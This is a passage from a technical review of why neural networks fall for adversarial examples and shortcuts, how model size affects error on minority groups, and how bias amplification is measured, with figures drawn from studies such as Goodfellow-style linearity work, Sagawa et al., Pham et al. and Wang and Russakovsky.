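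A deep network can at least learn to resist the attack. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, cut a maxout network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A linear model has much less room to improve, because its score cannot stay constant around each training example and still differ between examples.

Linearity could also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. If different models learn roughly the same linear function, changing the input in the same direction should fool them all. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and radial-basis networks, the figure was 54.3%.

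### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the original score grows with the number of inputs, as does the attack's effect on it, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. More inputs therefore do not by themselves make a linear model more vulnerable, but they can if the contributions to the original score largely cancel one another.

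They also built a task on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and use the whole right half. To change its answer, an attacker has to shift the right half past grey towards the other colour, which would change a human's answer too. Even on MNIST, the changes that fooled linear classifiers were visible and looked roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks look like meaningless noise.

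Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a model's decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data. Suppose the first of two inputs is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second always lies between −0.001 and 0.001. A model that uses only the first input classifies everything correctly, and an attacker has to move an example by 1 to reach the boundary. A model with the score x₁ + 100x₂ is just as accurate, because the second input contributes at most 0.1, but changing that input by about 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. Both models are linear, yet the second can be fooled by a change about one hundredth the size. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt.

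Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear around an image. A ReLU network divides any straight path through its input space into segments on which its output is exactly linear, and they found a way to calculate where each segment begins and ends. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many segments. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many segments per unit of distance as a path in a random direction. The slope along the path also differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average.

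These measurements count against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. Networks trained to resist attacks also had up to five times fewer segments, which fits the view that ordinary networks are too nonlinear. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer segments makes a network robust or whether robust training produces both. Linear models are still easy to fool when their weights are large, because the effect of a small attack depends on how steeply the output changes, and both linear and nonlinear functions can be steep.

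### Overlapping features

More recent work explains why some directions are so sensitive. A network often has to represent more features than a layer has units, so the features share units and interfere with one another. This sharing is called superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed that this interference is enough to produce adversarial examples in a network with no nonlinear activation function.

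Their artificial task is to choose the class with the most evidence. A network that has to represent four classes, north, east, south and west, with only two hidden units can place them like the points of a compass, so that evidence for west lowers the score for east. An input with 0.6 units of evidence for east and 0.5 for north belongs to east. If an attacker adds 0.2 units for west, the score for east falls to 0.4 and the network classifies the input as north, even though east still has the most evidence.

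In tests with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many hidden units, a standard search found attacks almost identical to the ones this geometry predicts, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, the search found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The models were linear in both cases, so the difference came from how tightly they had to pack their features.

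The pattern also appeared in deep image networks. When Stevinson and colleagues made a network represent ten classes with two units, interference predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and that no single cause accounts for all of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) similarly describes superposition as at least one cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training helps because the network drops features that small changes easily disturb, leaving fewer to pack together.

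Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still call the origins of adversarial examples "mysterious". They studied all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise to a person. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, these inputs varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along only 10 to 20. A region that fills so much of the input space is close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. But this does not single out nonlinear models, because a linear classifier assigns a class to everything on one side of a flat boundary, and that region also extends in every dimension.

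### Adversarial attacks and distribution shift

Resistance to adversarial examples differs from robustness under distribution shift. An attacker picks the small change to each input that does the most harm, while a distribution shift, such as a move to a new hospital, can change inputs a lot but isn't designed to cause errors. Training a model to withstand attacks can make it rely more on a shortcut. Suppose the core feature differs from zero by 0.1 and the shortcut by 1. An attack that moves each feature 0.05 toward zero removes half of the core feature's signal but only 5% of the shortcut's, so the shortcut becomes the more reliable predictor during training.

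Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens in a linear model with a core feature and a shortcut. They measure how well each feature separates the classes with a number m, which is the squared distance from a class centre to the midpoint, relative to the spread of the data. If τ is the weight the model gives to the shortcut, its accuracy in a group is

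Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) ),

where m₁ belongs to the core feature, m₂ belongs to the shortcut, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The sign is plus where the shortcut agrees with the label and minus where it does not. With m₁ = 1, m₂ = 4 and τ = 0.5, the model is right 98% of the time when the shortcut agrees and 24% when it disagrees. Halving τ changes these figures to 96% and 50%.

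Perturbing the training data can increase or decrease the model's reliance on the shortcut. Wang and colleagues found that when the shortcut was only moderately correlated with the label, attacks that limited the change to each input often reduced this reliance. When the correlation was very strong, the attacks helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the shortcut. Their experiments used artificial data, but they show that robustness to adversarial examples does not determine how well a model will perform under a distribution shift.

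### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the more general idea that training favours simple functions. They gave networks several features that each predicted the label perfectly but differed in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs to make the best use of it.

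One of their datasets had 50 inputs. On the simple input, all positive examples were above zero and all negative examples were below, so one cut-off separated them. On each of the other 49, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. To find out which inputs a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled an input's values among the examples, which removed its relation to the label.

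Shuffling all 49 complex inputs made no difference to the networks' predictions, while shuffling the simple one reduced their performance to chance. The same happened with 249 complex inputs and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, because networks trained without the simple input reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

Networks tend to rely on the simplest input, which need not be linear. When Shah and colleagues replaced the simple input with a five-band one and gave the others seven bands, networks used only the five-band input. Four standard image networks trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. On similar images, Teney and colleagues weakened this tendency, at least for a time, by using activation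 functions tuned for the photograph.

Networks relied on the simple input even when this made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple input predicted the label 95% of the time, and each of the complex inputs predicted it perfectly. Networks with one or two hidden layers relied only on the simple input and reached about 95% accuracy on new data.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The data had one linear input, one three-band input and many noise inputs. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear input were larger than those on the three-band input by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

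Relying on one feature makes a network easier to attack, because an attacker only has to change that feature. If the network combined all the features, the attacker would have to change many of them at once, and the size of the change needed would grow with the square root of their number. In the 50-input dataset, 99.6% of the most effective attack fell on the simple input. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes a related failure, in which training merges many robust local features into one that classifies normal data perfectly but fails under small changes, even though a more robust network exists.

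These results explain how a high-capacity network can be brittle, but they do not show that it is more brittle than a linear model. A linear model trained on the 50-input dataset would also depend on the simple input, since it cannot represent alternating bands. Applying the results to real data also relies on the conjecture that shortcuts in real data are usually simpler than the core features. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

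Simplicity bias can also affect groups of people unequally. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that it can harm some groups even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. This can happen just because one group's examples are harder for the model than another's.

### How the amount of data changes the preference

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will give up a simple shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule costs some number of bits, L, to describe. Each example then costs extra bits because the rule does not predict its label as well as the best possible rule would. If the average extra cost is D and there are N examples, then

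total cost = L + N × D.

A simple shortcut has a low L and a high D. With few examples, L matters most and the shortcut is cheaper. As N grows, a more accurate rule becomes worth its extra complexity. The change comes at

N = (L of the complex rule − L of the simple rule) / (D of the simple rule − D of the complex rule).

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on the core feature takes 600 bits and adds 0.1. The core rule has the shorter total description after 500 / 0.4 = 1,250 examples. Now suppose a third rule also uses complicated cues specific to the training hospitals. It takes 3,000 bits but adds only 0.02 per example, so its total becomes the shortest after 2,400 / 0.08 = 30,000 examples. More data therefore makes the learner more robust when it switches to the core rule, then less robust when it switches to the third.

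Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was small or large. The digit's shape was the core feature. Its colour was a simple shortcut, and small watermarks at the edge of the image were a complicated one, because a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. To estimate L, they measured how much data a network needed to learn each rule.

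In the test with a colour shortcut, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the test with watermarks, their reliance on shape rose with more data, then fell as the watermarks became worth learning. A larger set of watermarks delayed this fall. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

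This is good evidence that the same network can fail because its rule is too simple or too complex, depending on how much data it has. The failure at large N matches the argument that flexible models pick up fine details that do not carry over to new places. But the theory considers only rules that use one kind of feature at a time, while real networks mix features and switch gradually. Marty and colleagues also varied the data but not the model's nonlinearity, so the experiment does not show whether a more nonlinear network would switch sooner.

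### Shortcuts in linear models

If simple functions are part of the problem, linear models should learn shortcuts too. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that they do, even when the core feature is linear and always predicts the correct label.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs. One input was the core feature, which equaled the label (−1 or 1). Another was a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of training examples and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but had less than 40% accuracy on the test data, which is worse than guessing. Training for 50,000 passes through the data did not help.

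The reason lies in the usual training loss, called cross-entropy or log-loss. For an example with label y and score f, it is

log(1 + exp(−y × f)).

The example's margin is y × f, which is positive when the answer is right. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If a weighted sum can separate the classes perfectly, training keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution. That solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

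A model can reach the same margin with smaller weights by using a shortcut with large values than by using the core feature. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 noise inputs, a shortcut of size 10, and 10 training examples in which the shortcut is wrong. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the ordinary examples the same margin and adds only 0.01 to the sum. The 10 exceptions then have a margin of −1 and need another 2. The model can make up this difference by memorising their noise, which adds about 2² × 10 / 1,000 = 0.04. The total is somewhat higher than 0.05 because the noise weights also disturb the other examples, but it stays well below 1.

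The memorised noise does not help on new examples, because their noise is different. In the experiment, accuracy on new examples was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions are few enough and there are enough noise inputs. The model can have fewer parameters than training examples, so overparameterisation is not necessary.

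They also showed that the choice of loss affects shortcut learning. If all training examples have exactly the same margin and there are more examples than input variables, a linear model can use only the core feature. Losses that discouraged very large margins also reduced shortcut learning in image and language networks.

This seems to contradict the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are relatively unbiased, but the two experiments used very different data.

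| | Linear model nearly unbiased | Linear model relies on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Right 90% of the time | Always right |
| Classes | Overlap | A weighted sum separates them |
| Independent directions in the inputs | 2 | 300 |
| Training examples | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Best rule | Makes some use of the shortcut | Ignores the shortcut |

When classes overlap, no set of weights gets every example right, and enlarging the weights eventually adds more loss on the misclassified examples than it removes on the rest. The loss therefore has one lowest point, and training that reaches it corrects for the scale of the inputs. When a weighted sum can separate the classes, many different rules bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the size of the inputs influences which one training finds. The noise inputs also matter, because they let the model memorise the exceptions. Hermann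 and colleagues' data had 100 inputs but only two hidden features, so a linear model could not memorise the exceptions.

Linear models are therefore not always safe from shortcuts. A logistic regression trained on a few well-measured variables with overlapping classes uses data like that in the left column, while one trained on thousands of genes or pixels may use data closer to that in the right column. Neither experiment shows how a linear model and a deep network compare on data like that in the right column.

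### Where the explanations conflict

The two explanations imply different effects of making a network more linear. On Hermann and colleagues' data, replacing ReLU with the identity function reduced the excess reliance on the shortcut, and in Zhang and colleagues' proof it prevented the failure. The same replacement would not help on Shah and colleagues' data, because a linear model would still have to use the simple input. To become more robust there, a network would have to learn a more nonlinear function that also used the banded inputs.

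Both explanations can be true of the same network, because a nonlinear architecture can learn a nearly linear function. In Shah and colleagues' 50-input experiment, networks with nonlinear units learned a straight decision boundary. On Hermann and colleagues' data, a ReLU network that used only the shortcut would also have a straight boundary, but in the wrong place. Its architecture would have led it to a worse rule than the best linear model's, even though both rules were equally simple.

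A network's activation function and number of layers are therefore not enough to show whether it failed because the function it learned was too nonlinear. That requires measuring the learned function, for example by counting its linear segments around real inputs, and checking whether a linear model trained on the same data fails less.

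## Model size and errors on minority groups

A larger model can fit more of its training examples, including the few in which a shortcut points to the wrong label. If it memorises those few, it can keep using the shortcut for the rest. Sagawa and colleagues showed in a 2020 study of overparameterisation that this can raise the error on minority groups even while the average error falls. In later studies, the outcome depended heavily on the training method, and larger models often did no worse on minority groups than smaller ones.

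### Larger models under reweighted training

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence on it. Sagawa and colleagues mainly used reweighted training, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data:

reweighted loss = average over examples of [ loss / share of the example's group ].

Every group then has the same total weight. Images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so the formula multiplies the loss on each one by about 86.

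One of their two image tasks was to classify hair in the CelebA photographs as blonde or non-blonde. Gender is a shortcut because most of the blonde people are women. Blonde men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, an image network with 10 layers, at widths from 1 to 96. At width 1, the worst-group error was 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on new ones. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of the worst group on new images.

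The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions on random ReLU features of a pretrained network's output. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models with no training error, the lowest was 42.4%. On both datasets, the average error fell as the models grew.

The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blonde men and waterbirds on land, although they had classified every training example from those groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits the training examples through patterns that do not hold for new ones.

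### How memorisation preserves a shortcut

To find the cause, Sagawa and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples with 100 core inputs and 100 shortcut inputs. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was much less noisy than the core inputs. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the shortcut had caused the large models' higher error.

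They hypothesise that training favours whichever way of reaching zero training error requires the least memorisation. In the artificial data, the average of the 100 core inputs has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, so a model that uses only the core feature has to memorise about 480 of the 3,000 examples. A model that uses only the shortcut has to memorise the 300 examples in which the shortcut does not match the label.

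| Training data | Examples to memorise when using the shortcut | Examples to memorise when using the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples and has little noise | 300 | 480 |
| Shortcut agrees in 50% and has little noise | 1,500 | 480 |
| Shortcut agrees in 90% and is as noisy as the core feature | 680 | 480 |

The count is only approximate, because a model can combine the two features, but the simulations followed the same pattern. With balanced groups, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than all the smaller ones. A noisier shortcut also reduced the harm from overparameterisation, and small models did better only when the shortcut was informative enough relative to the core feature.

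Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. Its inputs are one core feature, one shortcut and N noise inputs. When N is large, the model can memorise exceptions through their noise, as in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, and training again leads to the max-margin solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. For some positive constants a, b and c, and noise of overall size s, the sums compare as follows:

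using only the shortcut: at most a + b × (number of minority examples) / s

using only the core feature: at least c × (number of all examples) / s.

If the minority is small enough, the shortcut gives the smaller sum. Under the theorem's conditions, a model with enough noise inputs misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a reweighted model without noise inputs can keep its error on the worst group below a quarter. The conditions are extreme, since they include an almost noiseless shortcut and at most one minority example in about 2,000. By comparison, the smallest group alone makes up about 1% of the training data in CelebA and Waterbirds.

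The proof also shows why reweighting stops working once a model can fit every training example. Long training then leads to the max-margin solution, which depends only on the requirement that each example reach a margin of at least 1. Counting an example 86 times repeats that requirement without changing it, so the solution is the same with or without group weights.

The model in the proof is linear, so the harm can occur without nonlinearity. It requires enough inputs that differ from example to example. The narrowest ResNet10 largely avoided the harm, although it is a nonlinear network.

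Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, separated the effect of memorisation from that of the shortcut. They used data similar to those of Puli and colleagues and trained the model both with and without noise inputs. Without noise inputs, the model first learned the shortcut but then had to switch to the core feature to fit the exceptions, whereas with them it memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. They proved that a linear model behaves this way in the limit of a very large training set.

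Evidence from real networks is less clear. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by You, Dai and colleagues (2025), traced memorised examples to particular channels (units) in a ResNet-50 image network trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on a minority group, but by no more than 2.2 on the majority groups. Accuracy on new images stayed fairly stable, as expected if those channels stored individual training examples.

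However, that network was far from memorising all its minority examples. Its accuracy on the two minority groups was 48% and 70% in training, and 36% and 57% on new images, so most of its errors on these groups were already present in training. By contrast, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models under standard training often classified every minority example correctly in training but did poorly on those groups in testing.

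### Why removing data can help

If large models keep the shortcut because it has few exceptions, removing examples that agree with it should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling, or randomly deleting examples until every group was as small as the smallest. This left 3.4% of the CelebA training data and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Among models trained on the remaining data, larger ones had lower average and worst-group errors.

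On CelebA, an overparameterised network trained on the subsample had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small network with reweighted training had nearly the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Subsampling and reweighting both balance the groups, but only subsampling changes how many examples a large model would have to memorise to use the core feature.

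Strong regularisation also helped large reweighted models by preventing them from fitting every training example, though it raised their average error. With one strong penalty, however, a small model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the artificial data, while larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds.

Both subsampling and reweighting require someone to label the groups. Bayat and colleagues developed a method that does not need group labels for the training data. It trains two networks on separate halves of the data and has each predict the labels in the other half. Neither network can have memorised examples it never saw, so its mistakes on them show where it relies on a shortcut. The method then gives the misclassified examples more weight when training the final model.

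Compared with standard training, this method reduced worst-group error from 52.8% to 9.5% on CelebA and from 27.4% to 11.9% on Waterbirds when the researchers used group labels in a separate validation set to select the model. Average error on Waterbirds rose from 2.7% to 9.6%. A network with enough capacity to memorise can therefore learn the core feature well, but it loses some of the accuracy that the shortcut provided on common cases.

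### Model size under standard training

Most people who train a model do not have group labels and use standard training. Sagawa and colleagues found that this method gave high worst-group error at every model size.

| Training method | CelebA, best small model | CelebA, overparameterised | Waterbirds, best small model | Waterbirds, overparameterised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Over 50% | Over 50% | About 44% | About 44% |
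| Reweighted | 25.6% | Over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Size thus did harm mainly by removing a benefit that reweighting had given small models. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined standard training more broadly in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varying the depth and width of several kinds of image network, including ResNet and VGG, and of BERT, a language model. Some networks started from random weights, while others had already been trained on a large general dataset and only needed fine-tuning, or further training on the new task.

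The image tasks were Waterbirds, predicting hair colour in CelebA, and predicting lipstick in CelebA, with earrings as a shortcut. BERT had to decide how two sentences from the MultiNLI dataset relate. Words such as "no" and "never" are a shortcut in that task because they appear far more often when the second sentence contradicts the first.

Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these comparisons. Size made little difference for networks that started from random weights. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size had no clear effect on the CelebA tasks. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one.

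These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because the training method determines what a small model has to learn. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of each class. A model that uses only the shortcut is wrong on 5% of the training data, which is a good score under standard training. Under reweighted training, the two groups it gets wrong have half the weight, so its weighted error is 50%, the same as guessing. A small model therefore has to learn the core feature to do well under reweighted training, but not under standard training. A large model can bring either loss close to zero by memorising the exceptions.

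*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) supports the finding for standard training with a mathematical analysis of a random-features model and two groups. It finds that making the model larger generally lowers the minority group's error or leaves it unchanged, even when the groups can't be distinguished by their inputs. As in the experiments, subsampling the majority group helps large models.

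Even if a larger model does no worse on minority groups, its error rate on them can still be high. Pham and colleagues compared their results with published ones for group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 60.5% with standard training and 15.4% with group DRO. On the CelebA hair task, the figures were 41.6% and 11.7%. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available and larger pretrained models when they are not.

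### Fine-tuning with balanced classes

Developers can get some of the benefit of group labels without having them by balancing the classes, since they always know the class of each training example, such as blonde or non-blonde. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested how class balancing changes the effect of model size in pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters.

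With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gains reached 12 percentage points among models that fitted every training example, and 40 points among models that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. The largest declines were on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which models can use mentions of groups such as women or Muslims as a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

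The right method depended on which group was small. Deleting examples from the larger class worked well on CelebA, where blonde men are a small part of the smaller class. It did harm on Waterbirds because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so the deletions removed most of the rare images of landbirds on water.

When the model was instead trained on all the data but shown the smaller class more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training and ended up no better than without balancing. Giving the smaller class more weight in the loss had the same result. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the few minority examples that the model sees repeatedly, which fits the memorisation account. Stopping training early appeared to prevent the collapse.

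They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing increased the benefit of larger networks, whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing improved worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend across sizes.

Fitting all the training data did not always reduce worst-group accuracy in these experiments. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving as models grew well beyond the size needed to reach zero training error, while on CivilComments it fell slightly. These results plausibly differ from Sagawa and colleagues' results with ResNet10 because pretraining had already taught the networks useful core features, but the experiments did not isolate this cause.

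### Fairness comparisons in 2026

The shortcut in Waterbirds is artificial, and most of the other evidence comes from a few datasets. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on seven image datasets. The table gives the accuracy on the worse-off group and the gap between groups for the shallowest and deepest networks. For the two skin-image datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, the score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant case above a randomly chosen benign one.

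| Dataset | Groups | Worse-off group, 18 layers | Worse-off group, 101 layers | Gap, 18 layers | Gap, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (wavy hair) | Gender | 83.8 | 83.6 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| UTKFace | Race | 91.8 | 92.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FairFace | Gender | 66.3 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Facet | Gender | 64.3 | 63.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| HAM10000 | Age | 84.7 | 85.4 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Fitz17k | Skin type | 88.4 | 88.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
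| Waterbirds | Background | 84.2 | 88.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Depth had no consistent effect on fairness. The gap grew with depth on five of the seven datasets, but every change was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the 18-layer network. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters during training, usually mattered more than depth or the number of examples per training step.

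These scores are not directly comparable with the worst-group errors in the earlier studies, because Tan and colleagues grouped the images by only one attribute. On Waterbirds, their land group combines rare waterbirds with common landbirds, which can hide poor performance on the waterbirds. A second measure compares the groups separately for each true label, with 100 meaning no difference. On Waterbirds, it rose from 66.5 for the shallowest network to 80.6 for the deepest. This clear improvement agrees with Pham and colleagues' result.

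Tan and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about images, without training them on the tasks. Averaged over several datasets, the gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points as LLaVA went from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points as Gemma 3 went from 4 billion to 27 billion. Switching model families generally changed the gap more than increasing model size within a family.

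The widest survey of model size and worst-group accuracy is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026). It covers 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, that match images to text descriptions. The models classify a picture by finding the closest description, again without training on the task. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, they classify a car as an urban or a country type and can use two shortcuts, the background and a second object such as a cow or a traffic light.

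Larger models tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly). The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on the CelebA hair task and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars figure rose to 0.19 with a different set of descriptions. The amount of training data correlated more consistently with performance, at 0.41 even on UrbanCars.

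The models in such correlations also differ in ways other than size, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model was 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The comparisons came from 11 series of models. From the smallest to the largest model, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell in all five SigLIP and SigLIP2 series. Of the other six series, four improved, one stayed the same and one fell. This is weak evidence for a general effect of size.

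Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on UrbanCars images in which both shortcuts agreed with the label, and at 0.16 on images in which both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context is reliable. The models never trained on the test's own training set, so memorising its minority examples cannot explain this pattern. Any shortcuts they used came from their general training data, and the quality of those data made a large difference. Models trained on a curated collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size.

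## Whether larger and deeper models amplify bias in their data

Direct measurements show that making a model more complex can raise or lower bias amplification. In the most carefully controlled experiment, the smallest and largest networks both amplified bias more than those in between. Linear models can also amplify bias. Studies of worst-group error do not settle whether complex models amplify bias, because a model can make many errors on a small group without exaggerating the link between group and label.

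### The first measurements

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported that a model amplified gender bias when identifying activities in photographs and the people performing them. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in the training set, but in only 16% of the model's predictions of cooking. Across 212 activities, the more common gender's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training data. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training data. However, only 46% of the activities showed any amplification.

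These results provide little evidence about the effect of complexity, because Zhao and colleagues did not compare simpler models with more complex ones. Their model also combined the two, using a deep network to extract features from each image and weighted sums of those features to score each possible answer.

Much of the amplification can come from the last step, when a model turns scores into decisions. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had published for a second dataset, where the task was to identify objects and the gender of the person shown. The model predicted a man in 75.6% of the images, although only 71.2% contained one. Moving the cut-off for predicting "man" so that the two shares matched, without changing the network, reduced the measured amplification from 4 percentage points to 0.1.

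The original measure also did not distinguish errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting gender. Men appeared in 70% of the training images with keyboards, but in 83% of those in which the model predicted a keyboard. The problem was in how the model predicted gender. It predicted men too often in images of keyboards (78% of the time) but keyboards too rarely in images of men, so the increase did not come from using the presence of a man to predict a keyboard. When Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on images with the people masked out, the original measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019. Their own measure of how gender affects the predicted object fell from 0.001 to −0.005, as would be expected with the people hidden.

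### Limits of the amplification score

A perfectly accurate model has a bias amplification of zero, however biased its data, because the score is measured relative to the correlations in the data. This is a reasonable standard when the labels are facts, such as whether a photograph contains an oven, but a poor one when the labels themselves reflect unfair treatment.

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Its bias amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at all realistic cut-offs, the two racial groups they compared had very different false-positive rates (the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had classed as high risk). The training labels for such tools also usually come from arrest records, so they depend on whom the police arrest.

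Some tasks have no correct answer to compare predictions with. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about occupations. The same predictions gave an amplification of 0.137 when the baseline was an equal split between "he" and "she", and −0.125 when the baseline was the actual share of men and women in each job.

Bias amplification also varies a lot between training runs, which makes architectures hard to compare. Wang and Russakovsky trained AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 five times each on photographs of celebrities. The three image networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but their confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped too much to rank them. Changing the balance of groups in the training data clearly affected amplification.

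### Capacity in a controlled experiment

Hall and colleagues avoided many of these problems by creating the bias themselves. They took the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images, and randomly assigned half of them to the positive class and the other half to the negative class. They then inverted the colours of some images to create two groups. Inversion doesn't change what object an image shows, but it is easy to detect, and a network trained to do so was right 96% of the time.

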